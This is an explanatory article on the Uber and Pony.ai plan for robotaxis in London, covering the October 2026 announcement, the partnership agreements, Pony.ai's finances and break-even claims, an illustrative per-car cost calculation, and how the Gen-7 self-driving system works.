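# Uber and Pony.ai's plan for robotaxis in London

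## What Uber and Pony.ai announced in October 2026

On 8 October 2026 Pony.ai, a Chinese developer of self-driving technology, announced that it was working with the ride-hailing company Uber to bring robotaxis to London. A robotaxi is a software-driven car that passengers hire by the ride, with or without a human supervisor on board. The London cars are to use Gen-7, the seventh generation of Pony.ai's system. In a post quoted in *Uber to bring Pony AI’s robotaxis to London network alongside Wayve* (Browning, 2026), Pony.ai said it expected road testing to start "in the coming weeks" and looked forward to working with officials on plans to "begin trials for self-driving vehicles under the UK's leading AV [automated vehicle] regulations". Those regulations stem from the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and require a company to get official approval before carrying passengers in an unsupervised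 car.

According to a company release that the Australian news agency AAP carried in August 2026, Uber started in 2010 and has provided more than 79 billion trips since then, and Pony.ai started in 2016. The two firms agreed that month to put more than 2,000 robotaxis into five European cities. Uber uses suppliers' self-driving systems rather than building its own, and in London it already had one supplier, the British company Wayve, whose cars carry Uber passengers with a supervisor on board. In Europe, Pony.ai supplies the technology and the know-how to operate it, Uber handles booking, payment and customer service, and a local company owns and runs the cars, according to The Next Web's *Pony.ai and Uber to put more than 2,000 Chinese robotaxis*.

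Pony.ai's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. Its fleet is growing quickly. It had 1,975 robotaxis at the end of June 2026, according to the company accounts cited in *小马智行Robotaxi将于伦敦启动道路测试，计划在欧洲五城部署超2000辆* (刘, 2026). By the end of September it had 2,768, and it aims to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026). The company is still losing money. It had an operating loss of $68.7 million that quarter on revenue of $44.6 million, about 40% of which came from robotaxi services.

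Before the October announcement, Pony.ai's founder and chief executive, James Peng, had told the trade publication Zag Daily at MOVE 2026, an industry event, that entering London was "definitely our ambition". He said there were "many moving parts" and gave no firm date. He also welcomed competition in what he called a huge market. The October post included a rough date for testing but none for carrying passengers.

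The sources differ on who made the announcement. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Officially Announces Expansion into London* (2026) and *小马智行Robotaxi即将落地伦敦，欧洲五城2000+辆计划持续提速* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, present it as a joint statement. A newswire item, 东方财富网's *小马智行与Uber将在伦敦测试第七代Robotaxi* (2026), traces it to Pony.ai's account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and a longer text in Croatian, *Robotaksiji Ponyja i Ubera stižu u London* (2026), is in the first person, with Pony.ai as the "we". So the timetable looks like Pony.ai's forecast of its own testing, and it is harder to tell how firmly Uber stands behind it. The Chinese coverage also repeats the companies' enthusiasm. Gasgoo and 金融界 say in nearly identical sentences that the partners' service in Zagreb, the Croatian capital, has validated Chinese self-driving technology in Europe, which suggests that they worked from the same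 text. Gasgoo gives no figures to support the claim.

### How a driverless trip would work

Robotaxi terms are easiest to follow through a single example journey. Suppose the service exists and a passenger uses Uber to book a Pony.ai car from Paddington station to Westminster on a wet weekday evening.

The car's *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving. It includes the sensors, the onboard computers and the programs that steer, brake and signal. The Uber app, which matches the passenger with the car and takes the payment, is not part of it.

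London's streets are often congested with cars, buses and bicycles, and pedestrians can legally cross in the middle of the road, which Newsday (2026) described as an added difficulty for automated cars. If a pedestrian steps out between two buses, the system has to detect the person and stop by itself, because it is meant to be a *Level 4* system. Level 4 systems drive without human help, but only within stated places and conditions. The levels come from a scale of 0 to 5 published by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 3, the system may hand the driving back to a person, who must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system that can't continue has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 would have no limits of place or weather, and no robotaxi company operates at that level.

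The stated places and conditions make up the *operational design domain*. For this trip it might be a set of mapped streets in central London, by day and night, in anything up to heavy rain. If the passenger decides to go on to a village in Kent, the operator has to refuse. If the domain excludes fog and thick fog comes down on the way, the car has to pull over somewhere safe. A reader therefore learns rather little from "Level 4" alone, since it covers both a car that can drive itself along one airport road in dry weather and a car that can cover most of a city in the rain.

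During testing, and often for some time after the first passengers are let in, a *safety driver* sits in the car, watches the system and is ready to take control. This protects people on the road but makes it harder to judge the software. If the safety driver brakes for the pedestrian between the buses before the software does, nobody sees what the software would have done alone. Engineers can replay the scene in simulation, but an outsider who hears only that the trip ended safely learns less about the software than they would from a trip with an empty driver's seat.

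Suppose a burst water main has closed the road ahead and the car stops at a row of cones. Staff in an office can look at the situation and advise the automated driving system, for instance by confirming that it may take a diversion. This is called *remote assistance*. The system still does the steering and braking, so a trip with no safety driver on board is a *driverless ride* even if remote staff helped.

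### Four stages that all get called a launch

Companies and headline writers use "launch" for several quite different events. It helps to keep four stages apart, with Pony.ai's own activities as examples.

| Stage | Who is in the car | Pony.ai example |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping and testing | Safety driver, no passengers | Manchester, October 2026 |
| Supervised rides | Safety driver and passengers | Zagreb, from April 2026 |
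| Driverless rides | Passengers only | Zagreb, for invited passengers, from September 2026 |
| Service at scale | Passengers only, with a large fleet and a wide area | Guangzhou, across more than 1,000 square kilometres |

A reasonable test for the start of the last stage is whether an ordinary person can book a driverless car across much of the city and rely on finding one. There is no agreed number of cars that marks it.

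A "commercial" robotaxi service is one run as a business, and its cars may still have safety drivers, as they did in Zagreb. Pony.ai, Uber and Verne, the Croatian company that runs the cars, started a service there in April 2026, according to 刘. In August, Uber said it had launched its first commercial robotaxi service in Europe, also in Zagreb. At the beginning of September, Newsday reported that the cars still needed safety drivers. On 10 September, Pony.ai and Verne began carrying passengers without safety drivers. Those passengers were invited, according to Pony AI's results. These events could be counted as three launches in one city within about five months.

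There was similar confusion in London in September, when Uber began offering rides in Wayve's cars. Every car carried a supervisor, so by the terms used here these were supervised rides, the second stage. *Uber launches first robotaxis in London (with human supervisors)* (Bonk, 2026) and CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) both mentioned the supervisors in their headlines. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) called the cars driverless in its headline.

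Pony.ai has described much the same progression in Dubai. According to its *Pony.ai Advances Dual-engine Business Strategy with Dubai Driverless Robotaxi Deployment* (2026), months of on-road validation came before driverless trials, and the company at the time expected to open a paid public service with hundreds of vehicles later in 2026. Moving from one stage to the next can take months even where the authorities are keen, and a company can stay at one stage for as long as its technology or its regulator requires.

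On 8 October, Pony.ai's London project had not reached the first of these stages, though the company said it expected to begin testing soon. It also mentioned "trials" under the new British rules, which would come later. These could be with or without members of the public on board, and Pony.ai gave no date for them. Browning described the announcement as putting a more concrete timetable behind Peng's ambition. That is fair for testing, but there was still no timetable for what most Londoners would call a robotaxi service.

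### What the companies left out

The reports of 8 and 9 October include no number of cars for London. The reported figure of more than 2,000 covers five European cities, and nobody has published London's share. Readers can't infer the size of the London plan from that total, because ten cars would be enough for a test programme, while a service that made any difference to how Londoners travel would need at least hundreds.

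The reports also give no date for the first passenger trip, supervised or not, and no service area. The area matters because it would be the first public clue to the operational design domain. Driving on wide roads in outer London is a different problem from driving through Soho on a Saturday night. The reports don't identify the car either. Gen-7 is a driving system, and Pony.ai has fitted it to three models, developed with the Chinese carmakers BAIC and GAC and with Toyota.

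The other gap is the fleet partner, the local company that would own or run the cars. Gasgoo describes the "co-built fleet" model that Pony.ai uses abroad but doesn't name a London partner. When Pony.ai published its results in November, Peng listed London among the cities where the company was working in this way, which implies that a partner exists or that Pony.ai is looking for one. According to The Next Web, local partners in this model pay for the vehicles and handle much of the regulatory paperwork. Until a company publicly takes on that role, it is unclear who would pay for a London fleet or deal with the authorities day to day.

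Companies often name a city before they have settled the details, and some of the details missing here depend on permissions that Pony.ai would have to obtain. Because of these omissions, the announcement is only weak evidence about whether, when or where Londoners will be able to ride, though it is good evidence that Pony.ai intended to test in London in the autumn of 2026.

### Manchester, a week later

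On 14 October, Browning (2026) reported in *Uber and Pony AI take robotaxis to Manchester* that the two companies had begun testing in the city. The cars were mapping the streets with safety drivers behind the wheel and no passengers. Manchester became the first British city outside London where companies had announced tests for a robotaxi service, although self-driving buses and shuttles were already on trial elsewhere. One of these, the Cambridge Connector, takes passengers on public roads with safety drivers on board.

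The companies were more open about Manchester, naming Verne, their partner in Zagreb, as part of the programme. Browning describes Verne's contribution vaguely, as an "operational framework". Sia (2026), in *Pony.ai launches Gen-7 Robotaxi testing in Manchester*, describes Verne as managing the local fleet, with Pony.ai supplying the technology and Uber finding the passengers. Sia also gives a reason for wanting a second British city. Manchester would test the system on a different kind of traffic from London's because, like other mid-sized European cities, it has several centres, many short trips and close links between the city and its suburbs. Pony.ai itself pointed to the nearly 6 million journeys people make in Greater Manchester every day, but that figure covers all travel and is little guide to how many people would choose a robotaxi.

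The companies again did not disclose how many vehicles were involved or set a timetable for carrying passengers. Transport for Greater Manchester, the region's transport authority, confirmed that it had received no applications to operate driverless taxis. The government had been accepting applications since May for a pilot scheme that allows taxi and bus services without a safety driver, but Pony.ai and Uber had not said that their Manchester cars would carry passengers under it. Mapping with a safety driver is the earliest stage of the work, and a person may do much of the driving during it.

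### Whether testing in London has begun

Pony.ai gave its most recent dated update on 18 November 2026, in its third-quarter results. It said it was advancing deployment in London and Manchester and that road tests were under way in Manchester. It did not say that tests had started in London, although almost six weeks earlier it had promised them "in the coming weeks". By early December, the press does not appear to have reported that they had started.

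Pony.ai had probably not started testing in London by 18 November, which would mean that Manchester, the city it announced second, went first. Its results filing mentioned road tests in Manchester in the same sentence as its plans for London, and the company would have had good reason to mention London tests too if there had been any. But it had no duty to report a handful of test cars, and London tests may have begun quietly, or shortly after the filing.

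## The agreements and accounts behind the 2,000-car plan

Nearly everything the public knows about the 2,000 cars comes from Pony.ai, Uber and Verne, through press releases, stock-exchange filings and calls with analysts. These statements are fairly reliable about the past, because a listed company can face legal action for misstating how many cars it had, but much less reliable about the future. The companies also choose which figures to publish, and Uber has a financial interest in Pony.ai's success because it bought shares when Pony.ai listed in Hong Kong in November 2025.

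### Three agreements in fifteen months

Uber and Pony.ai announced their first agreement in May 2025, in *PONY AI Inc. and Uber Announce Strategic Partnership to Advance Autonomous Mobility*. Pony.ai's robotaxis were to join the Uber app later that year, starting in "a key market in the Middle East", with a safety driver on board during the pilot phase. The companies did not say how many cars were involved or mention any money. Fifteen months later, they still described the Middle East service as planned. The joint service they cited was in Zagreb, where Uber's customers could not yet book the cars through its app in mid-August 2026. The launch forecast for 2025 seems to have slipped by most of a year.

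The agreement of March 2026 was more specific, since it dealt mainly with one city, Zagreb. According to the joint release from Verne, Pony.ai and Uber, Verne would own the cars, run the service and lead the effort to get regulatory approval. Pony.ai would supply the driving system. Uber would offer the rides on its network, and Verne would also offer them through its own app. Road testing in Zagreb had already begun, and the service opened the following month. The release was less specific about expansion and investment. The companies hoped for "thousands of robotaxis over the next few years" and would "potentially" expand to other cities. Uber said it "intends to invest" in Verne, without naming a sum.

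The 2,000-car figure first appeared in August 2026, in *Pony.ai and Uber Expand Partnership to Deploy Over 2,000 Robotaxis in Europe* (2026). The title is firmer than the text, in which the companies announce "plans to collaborate on the deployment" of the cars. They named no city except Zagreb, set no deadline and didn't say who would buy the cars, but promised further details in phases. Under the published wording, the companies could have only 200 of these cars in Europe in 2030 without breaking a promise. The contract may be stricter, but the companies have not published it.

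Some press coverage made the plan sound more settled than this. Lahiri's article is headlined *Uber and China's Pony AI to launch over 2,000 robotaxis across Europe*, and Tech.eu's *Uber ups robotaxi offensive in Europe, with partnership expansion* describes the companies as already "deploying" the cars across four cities. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai, Uber Expand Partnership, Planning to Deploy Over 2,000 Robotaxis* correctly gives five cities, including Zagreb, since the release describes an expansion from Zagreb "to four additional cities in Europe". An even split would put 400 cars in each city, but nobody has said the split would be even. London and Manchester appear to be two of the four additional cities. As of late November, the companies do not seem to have named the other two.

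Accounts also differ on how firm Pony.ai's wider overseas plans are. The European cars are among more than 4,000 that Pony.ai hopes to place outside China. *Pony.ai Reports Record Growth in Paid Robotaxi Services*, a company blog post, describes these deployments as "planned and potential". A Chinese news report on the company's results, *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (杨, 2026), says Uber and other partners have "committed" to them. But in the results themselves, which it filed with the Hong Kong exchange in November, Pony.ai described the agreements for these cars as still under negotiation. The filing deserves the most weight because a regulator is most likely to hold the company to it.

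### Who does what, and who pays for an idle car

Pony.ai calls its arrangement with Uber and the local companies a "joint deployment" model. Pony.ai supplies the driving system, Uber brings the customers, and a fleet partner charges, cleans, repairs and parks the cars. In Zagreb the fleet partner, Verne, also owns the cars, but the companies said in August that different partners could handle funding and ownership in different markets, and that one company could take on several roles.

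The arrangement appeals to Pony.ai because it can grow with its partners' money. On the company's *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), James Peng, the chief executive, told analysts that partners "will fund vehicles and we can share success together". 杨 explains that Pony.ai earns money when a partner buys the cars, then collects a technology fee for as long as the cars are in service.

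If one of these cars sits idle for a day, it still loses value, and its owner still has to pay for insurance and parking. Uber loses only its cut of the rides the car would have provided, and very little if the customers take an ordinary Uber instead. Pony.ai has already been paid for the car, but it would also lose some income that day if its licence fee is a share of the fares rather than a fixed monthly amount. The companies haven't published those terms.

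Most of the cost of an idle car falls on its owner, at least at first, and the London fleet still has no named owner. If the cars stay idle for months, Pony.ai will suffer too. 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, argues that under the model as a whole, partners whose cars do not attract enough bookings will have little reason to buy more or renew their licences. Uber could also take on more of the risk if it invests in Verne or agrees to fund cars itself.

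This division of work also helps explain why Uber deals with so many developers of self-driving cars. Besides Pony.ai and Wayve, it has agreements with the Chinese companies WeRide, for Madrid, and Baidu, for Dubai. Uber doesn't know which system will work best, or which will get a permit first in a given city, and adding another supplier costs it far less than building a driving system would. Having several suppliers also gives it more bargaining power. Uber's human drivers can meet peak demand, such as on Friday nights, so robotaxi owners can keep their fleets small enough to stay busy all day.

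Uber's involvement is weak evidence that Pony.ai's London service will succeed, because Uber could carry on with Wayve and its ordinary drivers even if Pony.ai never carried a passenger there. Pony.ai has alternatives too, through its European partnerships with Bolt, a ride-hailing rival of Uber, and the carmaker Stellantis.

### Could Pony.ai supply 2,000 cars?

Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis on 23 November 2025, according to *PONY AI Inc. Realized Gen-7 Robotaxi city-wide UE Breakeven* (2025). The fleet reached 1,446 by late March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Pony AI Achieves Per Vehicle Profit Milestone in Two Cities* (2026), and AutoTechInsight's *Pony.ai reports second-quarter robo-taxi revenue* (2026) gives 1,975 for 30 June. The European plan announced in August would put 2,000 cars on the road, about as many as Pony.ai had in its whole fleet at midyear.

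Pony.ai's fleet grew by 793 cars in three months, to 2,768 at the end of September. At that pace, adding 2,000 more would take under eight months. Europe would have to compete with Chinese cities for them, but production alone is unlikely to delay the plan for years. Pony.ai also has a good record of forecasting its fleet size. It passed its 2025 target of 1,000 cars, then raised its 2026 target from 3,000 to 3,500, which it would reach by adding 732 cars in the last quarter. Its forecast about the Middle East was less accurate. Pony.ai and its manufacturers mostly control how many cars get built, but opening in a new country also depends on regulators and local partners.

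Money is not an immediate obstacle either. Pony AI had $1.15 billion in cash and similar holdings at the end of September. Its free cash outflow, the cash used by operations and investment, was $78.2 million for the quarter. At that rate, the money would last more than three and a half years.

The accounts look weaker as evidence of a profitable business. Revenue grew by 75% from the same quarter of 2025, but the operating loss fell only from $69.7 million to $68.7 million. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of providing the services and products, was $7.9 million, while research and development alone cost $60.1 million. Pony.ai reported its first quarterly net profit for the last quarter of 2025, but its chief financial officer, Leo Wang, attributed that mainly to gains on investments in other companies. In the third quarter of 2026, the net loss more than doubled to $136.3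 million, mainly because the company's financial assets fell in value. The operating loss is the better guide to the robotaxi business because these investment gains and losses have little to do with it.

Robotaxi revenue rose from $12.1 million in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.8 million in the third. Year-on-year growth fell from 691% to 165% because revenue was much higher in the third quarter of 2025 than in the second.

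A more awkward problem is that robotaxi revenue includes sales of cars to partners as well as passengers' fares. 虎嗅网 points out that in the first nine months of 2026, Pony.ai's revenue from products grew almost twice as fast as its revenue from services, mainly because it was delivering robotaxis to partners. If a fleet partner bought 200 cars for London, Pony.ai's revenue would rise even if the cars stayed in their depot. Pony.ai says that fare revenue grew by nearly 400% over the year to the third quarter, but its results don't give the amount in dollars.

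### What "break-even" covers

Pony.ai often says its Gen-7 cars have reached "unit economics breakeven" in some Chinese cities, meaning that a car's income covers its costs. The claim matters for London because the company uses it to persuade partners to pay for fleets.

The company first made the claim for Guangzhou. On the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), Wang said each Gen-7 car there was bringing in an average of 299 yuan a day, after discounts and refunds, from 23 orders. That is about $45 at the exchange rate in Pony.ai's latest accounts, or roughly $2 a ride. The averages covered only two weeks, soon after the new cars' commercial launch. That is a short time to judge a business, particularly when the cars are new and need few repairs, and some customers may be trying them out of curiosity.

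The evidence from Shenzhen is somewhat better. In *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*, the company reported a daily average of 338 yuan (about $50) per car for all of February 2026, again from 23 orders. February included the Chinese New Year holiday, when orders rose to 26 a day, so it may have been a better month than most. The 394 yuan that Peng reported for March was a single-day peak.

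On the cost side, Pony.ai counts the following for each car:

- the falling value of the vehicle and its self-driving equipment, spread over six years;
- charging, maintenance, insurance, parking and network connections;
- remote assistance and staff on the ground.

This is a reasonable list of the costs of keeping a car on the road. It includes the cost of the car itself, and leaving that out would have made the result look better. Some of these costs have been falling. Pony.ai has cut the cost of the Gen-7 equipment sharply compared with the previous generation, and in 2025 it was aiming to have one remote assistant for every 30 cars. When it renewed its insurance in 2026, the premium for each Gen-7 car fell by 19%, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a human driver.

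Still, the result depends on assumptions that nobody outside the company can check, including that the cars last six years. If they lasted only four, yearly depreciation would be 50% higher, and a car that just breaks even on the six-year assumption would make a loss. Pony.ai has not published the amounts behind each item on the list, and outsiders can't work them out from its accounts, which combine fares with car sales.

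The published lists leave out many costs. 虎嗅网 names head-office research, launching in a new city and expansion abroad. The lists also omit interest on the money tied up in the cars, and commission for a booking platform such as Uber, which would matter a good deal in London. Pony.ai's operating expenses were $76.6 million in the third quarter of 2026. Divided by the average of its fleet at the beginning and end of the quarter, that is about $350 per robotaxi per day, seven times what a car took in fares in Shenzhen. The $350 is a little too high, because some of the money went on self-driving trucks and other products. But even if every robotaxi cleared $10 a day after its own running costs, Pony.ai would need more than 80,000 of them to cover operating expenses on that scale.

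Caixin Global described the Chinese results as a "per vehicle profit" milestone, and also reported that the company's adjusted net loss for 2025 had widened by more than 30%, to 1.2 billion yuan. A company can lose money even when its cars break even, because those cars contribute nothing to its other expenses. Breaking even per car still matters, since a robotaxi company whose cars lose money on every trip loses more as it grows.

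### One London car for one day

London attracts Pony.ai partly because fares are higher there. In its November results, the company said it was focusing on overseas markets with relatively high fares. Wages are also higher in London, which raises the cost of testing and supervised rides, when the operator has to pay someone to sit in the car.

The following calculation is an illustration. The number of trips, the car's six-year life and the ratio of remote assistants to cars come from Pony.ai's figures for China, and every other input is an assumption. The car runs 16 hours a day and makes 23 trips at an average of £12 after discounts and tax. The car and its equipment cost £48,000. The safety driver and the remote assistant each cost £20 an hour, including the employer's contributions. The calculation treats Uber, Pony.ai and the fleet partner as one business, so it leaves out commission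 and licence fees, which only divide the money among them.

| Per car per day (assumed) | With a safety driver | Without |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fares: 23 trips at £12 | £276 | £276 |
| Lost value of car and equipment | £22 | £22 |
| Insurance | £15 | £15 |
| Charging | £12 | £12 |
| Cleaning, repairs, parking and network | £40 | £40 |
| Remote assistance: one person for 30 cars | £11 | £11 |
| Safety driver: 16 hours at £20 | £320 | £0 |
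| Total cost | £420 | £100 |
| **Result** | **−£144** | **+£176** |

With these numbers, the safety driver accounts for about three-quarters of the cost, and the fares wouldn't cover even the driver's wages. To break even, the supervised car would need 35 trips a day, or more than two an hour without a break, while the driverless car would need nine a day.

Different assumptions would change the size of the loss. At £19 a trip, for example, the supervised car would just about cover its costs. But an ordinary Uber would do better at that price, because it has the same main cost, a paid person in the front seat, without the self-driving equipment or remote staff. To match it, the supervised car would have to charge more or stay busier, and a car that can work only on approved streets will struggle to do either. A company may still have good reasons to offer supervised rides, such as testing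 the system with real passengers or satisfying a regulator, but it has to treat the losses as a development cost.

Removing the safety driver would not make a small fleet profitable. If mapping, permits, a depot and a local team cost £3 million a year, a fleet of 20 cars would have to cover about £410 per car per day, far more than the £176 left over for each driverless car in the table. With 500 cars, the cost would fall to about £16 per car per day.

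## How the Gen-7 car drives itself

Pony.ai fits the Gen-7 kit of sensors, computers and software to three electric models: the Toyota bZ4X, BAIC's Alpha-T5 and GAC's Aion V. By November 2026 all three were in driverless commercial service in China, according to its third-quarter results. Neither Browning nor Sia named the model used in the Manchester tests. Toyota sells a right-hand-drive bZ4X in Britain, which would make it a convenient choice, but Pony.ai also has agreements with BAIC and GAC to deploy cars overseas.

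Pony.ai describes the system most fully in its annual report to the American securities regulator, which it also published in Hong Kong as *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026). The report is for investors, and it lists many parts and techniques but includes few measurements of how well they work.

### Sensors, computers and maps

Each car has nine lidars, 14 cameras and four radars, plus four microphones, two water sensors and collision sensors. A lidar measures distances with laser beams and builds a three-dimensional picture of the street, by day or night. The cameras capture colour and detail, such as a red light or the wording on a sign. Radar gives a coarser picture, but it measures speed as well as distance and works best in rain, snow and fog. The sensors' fields of view overlap, so the car doesn't depend on any one of them.

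Pony.ai gives a maximum detection range of 650 metres for the whole sensor set and 300 metres for the radars. It doesn't say how large an object must be, or what the weather must be like, for the sensors to detect it at 650 metres. Long range is useful on fast roads, but less so on London side streets, where parked vans often block the view.

The sensor data go to a computer with four Nvidia Orin chips. Together the chips can perform 1,016 trillion operations a second, Tiancheng Lou, Pony.ai's chief technology officer, told analysts on the *First Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025). Efficient software can run on less computing power, so this number is a poor guide to how well a car drives. Pony.ai trains large models, then uses them to train smaller ones that fit in the car, a technique called distillation. The company has since announced a successor to the computer in *Pony.ai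 Announces New Generation Autonomous Driving Compute Platform*, but Gen-7 runs on the Orin chips.

To stay in its lane, the car needs a much more exact position than a phone usually provides. It works out where it is by combining satellite positioning, an inertial unit that tracks acceleration and turning, and a stored high-definition map. Such maps typically record lane edges, stop lines, crossings and traffic lights. The maps are especially helpful among tall buildings, where satellite signals are unreliable.

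### From detection to braking

The software first turns millions of sensor readings into a list of objects, which engineers call perception. Pony.ai uses a single neural network to combine lidar points, camera images and radar echoes. Its engineers add some fixed rules, for instance that pedestrians don't usually move faster than 10 metres per second, about the pace of an Olympic sprinter. Such a rule can help remove false detections, such as a reflection that seems to leap across the road.

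The software then predicts several possible paths for every road user it detects and gives each path a probability. The planning software uses these predictions to choose a route and speed. It draws on game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, because a cyclist may behave differently if the car slows down. Pony.ai says the planner looks for the best action under each prediction while staying prepared for the worst case. The company asked people to rate examples of driving for safety, comfort and efficiency, then trained the planner to get better ratings.

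Many developers now train a system "end to end", meaning one learning process covers everything from sensor readings to driving. Pony.ai has adopted some of this but kept the separate stages and some of the hand-written rules. Cheng reports in *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving* that the company prefers several smaller models to a single enormous one because they run more efficiently and need less computing power.

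### A pedestrian between two vans

Suppose a Gen-7 car is driving along a residential street in Hackney with a 20 mph limit. Vans are parked on both sides, leaving just enough room for two cars to pass. A pedestrian steps out between two of the vans, ten metres ahead, as an oncoming car approaches.

The robotaxi can't swerve because of the oncoming car, so it has to brake. At first its sensors may detect only a shoulder and a leg. Once the software has identified a pedestrian, it has to allow for the person walking on, stopping at the edge of the van or stepping back. If the planner assumes the worst case, it brakes at once.

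Whether the car stops in time depends largely on its speed. These estimates assume that the brakes act half a second after the pedestrian comes into view, then slow the car by 7 metres per second each second, which is hard braking on a dry road. The half-second is a guess, because Pony.ai describes its system as fast without giving a reaction time. From 20 mph, the car needs 10.2 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about walking pace. From 15 mph, it needs 6.6 metres and stops well short. On a wet road, with braking of 4 metres per second each second, it needs 14.5 metres from 20 mph and 9.0 metres from 15 mph. A human driver who took a second and a half to react would need about 19 metres to stop from 20 mph on a dry road.

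So it helps a lot if the car slows down before there is anyone to detect. Pony.ai's account of its prediction software covers road users the car has already observed, and it is less clear how the system handles people who might be hidden behind a van. Good human drivers have learned from experience to slow down on a street like this, and Pony.ai tries to supply that experience in simulation.

### Practising in simulation

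The simulator, PonyWorld, is a world model, which generates street scenes, including the car's sensor readings, and models how other road users respond to the car. In a process called reinforcement learning, the driving software tries to get through a scene, receives a score and adjusts itself to score better next time. If it passes parked vans at 20 mph and hits a simulated child, it scores badly, and after enough variations of the scene it should tend to slow down beside parked vans.

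Pony.ai says it simulates scenes such as a child suddenly appearing, open manholes, and debris falling from the vehicle in front. Its engineers have also simulated pedestrians in unusual poses, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's James Peng* (2026). The company argues that a system that only imitates human drivers will have their limits, and that some dangers are too rare to encounter often enough in road tests. In April 2026 it launched PonyWorld 2.0, which is meant to find weaknesses in the software's driving and focus training on them.

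Pony.ai's annual report puts this training at more than ten billion miles of simulated driving a week, but Lou told analysts it was more than ten billion kilometres, which is 38% less. The discrepancy matters less than whether the simulated people behave like real ones. If simulated pedestrians nearly always look before they step out, even a hundred billion miles will prepare the car poorly for real pedestrians who don't.

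According to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai unveils seventh-generation Robotaxis at AUTO SHANGHAI 2025* (2025), Pony.ai claimed at the Gen-7 launch that the resulting system was ten times safer than a human driver, based on 500,000 hours of driverless operation by its existing fleet. That ratio means little unless the company specifies which crashes it counts and which human drivers it uses for comparison. The fleet also logged those hours before the Gen-7 cars entered service. Pony.ai also expects that PonyWorld can train the system for "95% of extreme weather conditions", but doesn't explain how it counts the conditions.

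### When something breaks

If a fault occurs, Gen-7 is supposed to switch to a degraded mode and drive to a safe place. If the fault is too serious for that, the car should stop in its lane without hitting anything. The two fallback modes run on hardware that is physically separate from the main system. The power supply, steering and brakes also have backups, so that no single failure leaves the car out of control.

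When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai's fallback system pulled its cars over, and staff checked that each had stopped safely and phoned the passengers, according to Wong's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. The cars stopped safely, but there are evidently limits to the claim in Pony.ai's *Annual Report 2025* that its driverless fleet can operate around the clock "even in inclement weather".

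Stopping in the lane may protect the passengers but cause trouble for other people. On the Hackney street, a stopped robotaxi would take up half the available width, and a fire engine might not get past until someone moved the car.

### Help from an office

Pony.ai's remote assistants could advise the stopped car but not drive it away. If it can't move by itself, a ground crew has to go to it. The company says keeping remote staff away from the controls also reduces the risk from hackers.

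In 2025, Pony.ai said one assistant could monitor up to 20 cars, up from three a year earlier, and it was aiming for 30. Waymo, Alphabet's American robotaxi company, had about 70 assistants on duty for roughly 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. Yet the bank Goldman Sachs, whose estimate Wong also cites, puts the current ratio at only six vehicles per remote staff member. Different ways of counting may explain part of the gap. A company needs at least four full-time employees to staff one desk day and night, so 20 cars per person on duty is about five per person on the payroll.

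The cars need less help than they used to. Song Yun, who has worked in remote assistance at Pony.ai since 2022, remembers robotaxis stopping behind parked vehicles and waiting for guidance. They can now usually drive round by themselves, which would be essential in much of London. Temporary closures still cause difficulty. Lou told analysts in 2025 that the cars could recognise a traffic officer's gestures without human support, but Wong describes an assistant suggesting a new route when an officer turns traffic away. Both accounts could be true, because recognising a closure is easier than deciding where to go instead.

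New assistants train for about a month, then typically spend six months working under an experienced colleague. They also have to learn the local roads and pick-up points. Pony.ai would therefore have to start hiring for London well before its first driverless rides, and British permit conditions may add further requirements. The assistants need live pictures from the cars, which raises the question of where those data go.

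### How the kit became cheaper

Pony.ai says the parts in the Gen-7 self-driving kit cost 70% less than those in the sixth generation. That figure excludes the car itself and the cost of developing the software. The company cut the cost of computing by 80% and of lidar by 68%. It replaced industrial-grade components with automotive-grade ones designed for mass-produced cars, and made its software efficient enough to run on cheaper chips.

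The new lidars are cheaper types, and Lou acknowledged that the choice "may involve some trade-offs in individual sensor performance". He said better software made up for this by reducing stray readings by a factor of up to 30. His account is plausible, especially since he admitted a possible drawback, but Pony.ai hasn't published a comparison of how well the old and new cars detect pedestrians.

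Pony.ai hasn't given the kit's price either. Peng told reporters that the Gen-7 cars cost 20% to 30% less than Waymo's but gave no exact figures, according to TechNode's *China's Waymo rival Pony.ai slashes self-driving stack cost by 70%* (2025). Pony.ai expects a complete robotaxi in China to cost less than 230,000 yuan (about $34,000) in 2027, according to Index.vn's *Pony.ai advances robotaxi commercialization at Auto China 2026* (2026). A car for Britain would probably cost more after shipping and changes to meet British rules.

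Durability also affects the cost. Pony.ai bases its cost figures on a Chinese standard of 600,000 kilometres of use, according to ChinaEVHome's *Pony.ai Debuts Seventh-Gen Robotaxi with 1016 TOPS, Cuts Cost 70%* (2025). Over the six years the company assumes in its break-even calculations, that is about 270 kilometres a day. Mass production began only in mid-2025, so no one will know for years how many of the cars last that long.

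### Adapting the car to Britain

Most of the hardware can stay the same for driving on the left, since the sensors cover every direction. The software needs more work, because in Britain the difficult turn across oncoming traffic is to the right and passengers usually need to get out on the left. Pony.ai has some experience of driving on the left in Singapore, where it began operating in March 2026 after road tests the previous year.

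Traffic moves clockwise around British roundabouts, and drivers entering them give way to traffic from the right. CBS News singled out London's "countless" roundabouts as a challenge for robotaxis. Judging when a gap is big enough to enter is difficult, and an overcautious car could wait a long time at a busy roundabout, frustrating the drivers behind it.

The software also has to recognise British road markings, such as the white zigzags beside pedestrian crossings and the yellow grids that drivers may not enter unless their exit is clear. Bus lanes are awkward because their rules depend on the time of day and the type of vehicle. Black cabs can use most of London's bus lanes, while ordinary Ubers generally can't use them. Pony.ai can give its models some traffic rules directly, alongside the sensor data, so the software wouldn't have to learn every rule from examples.

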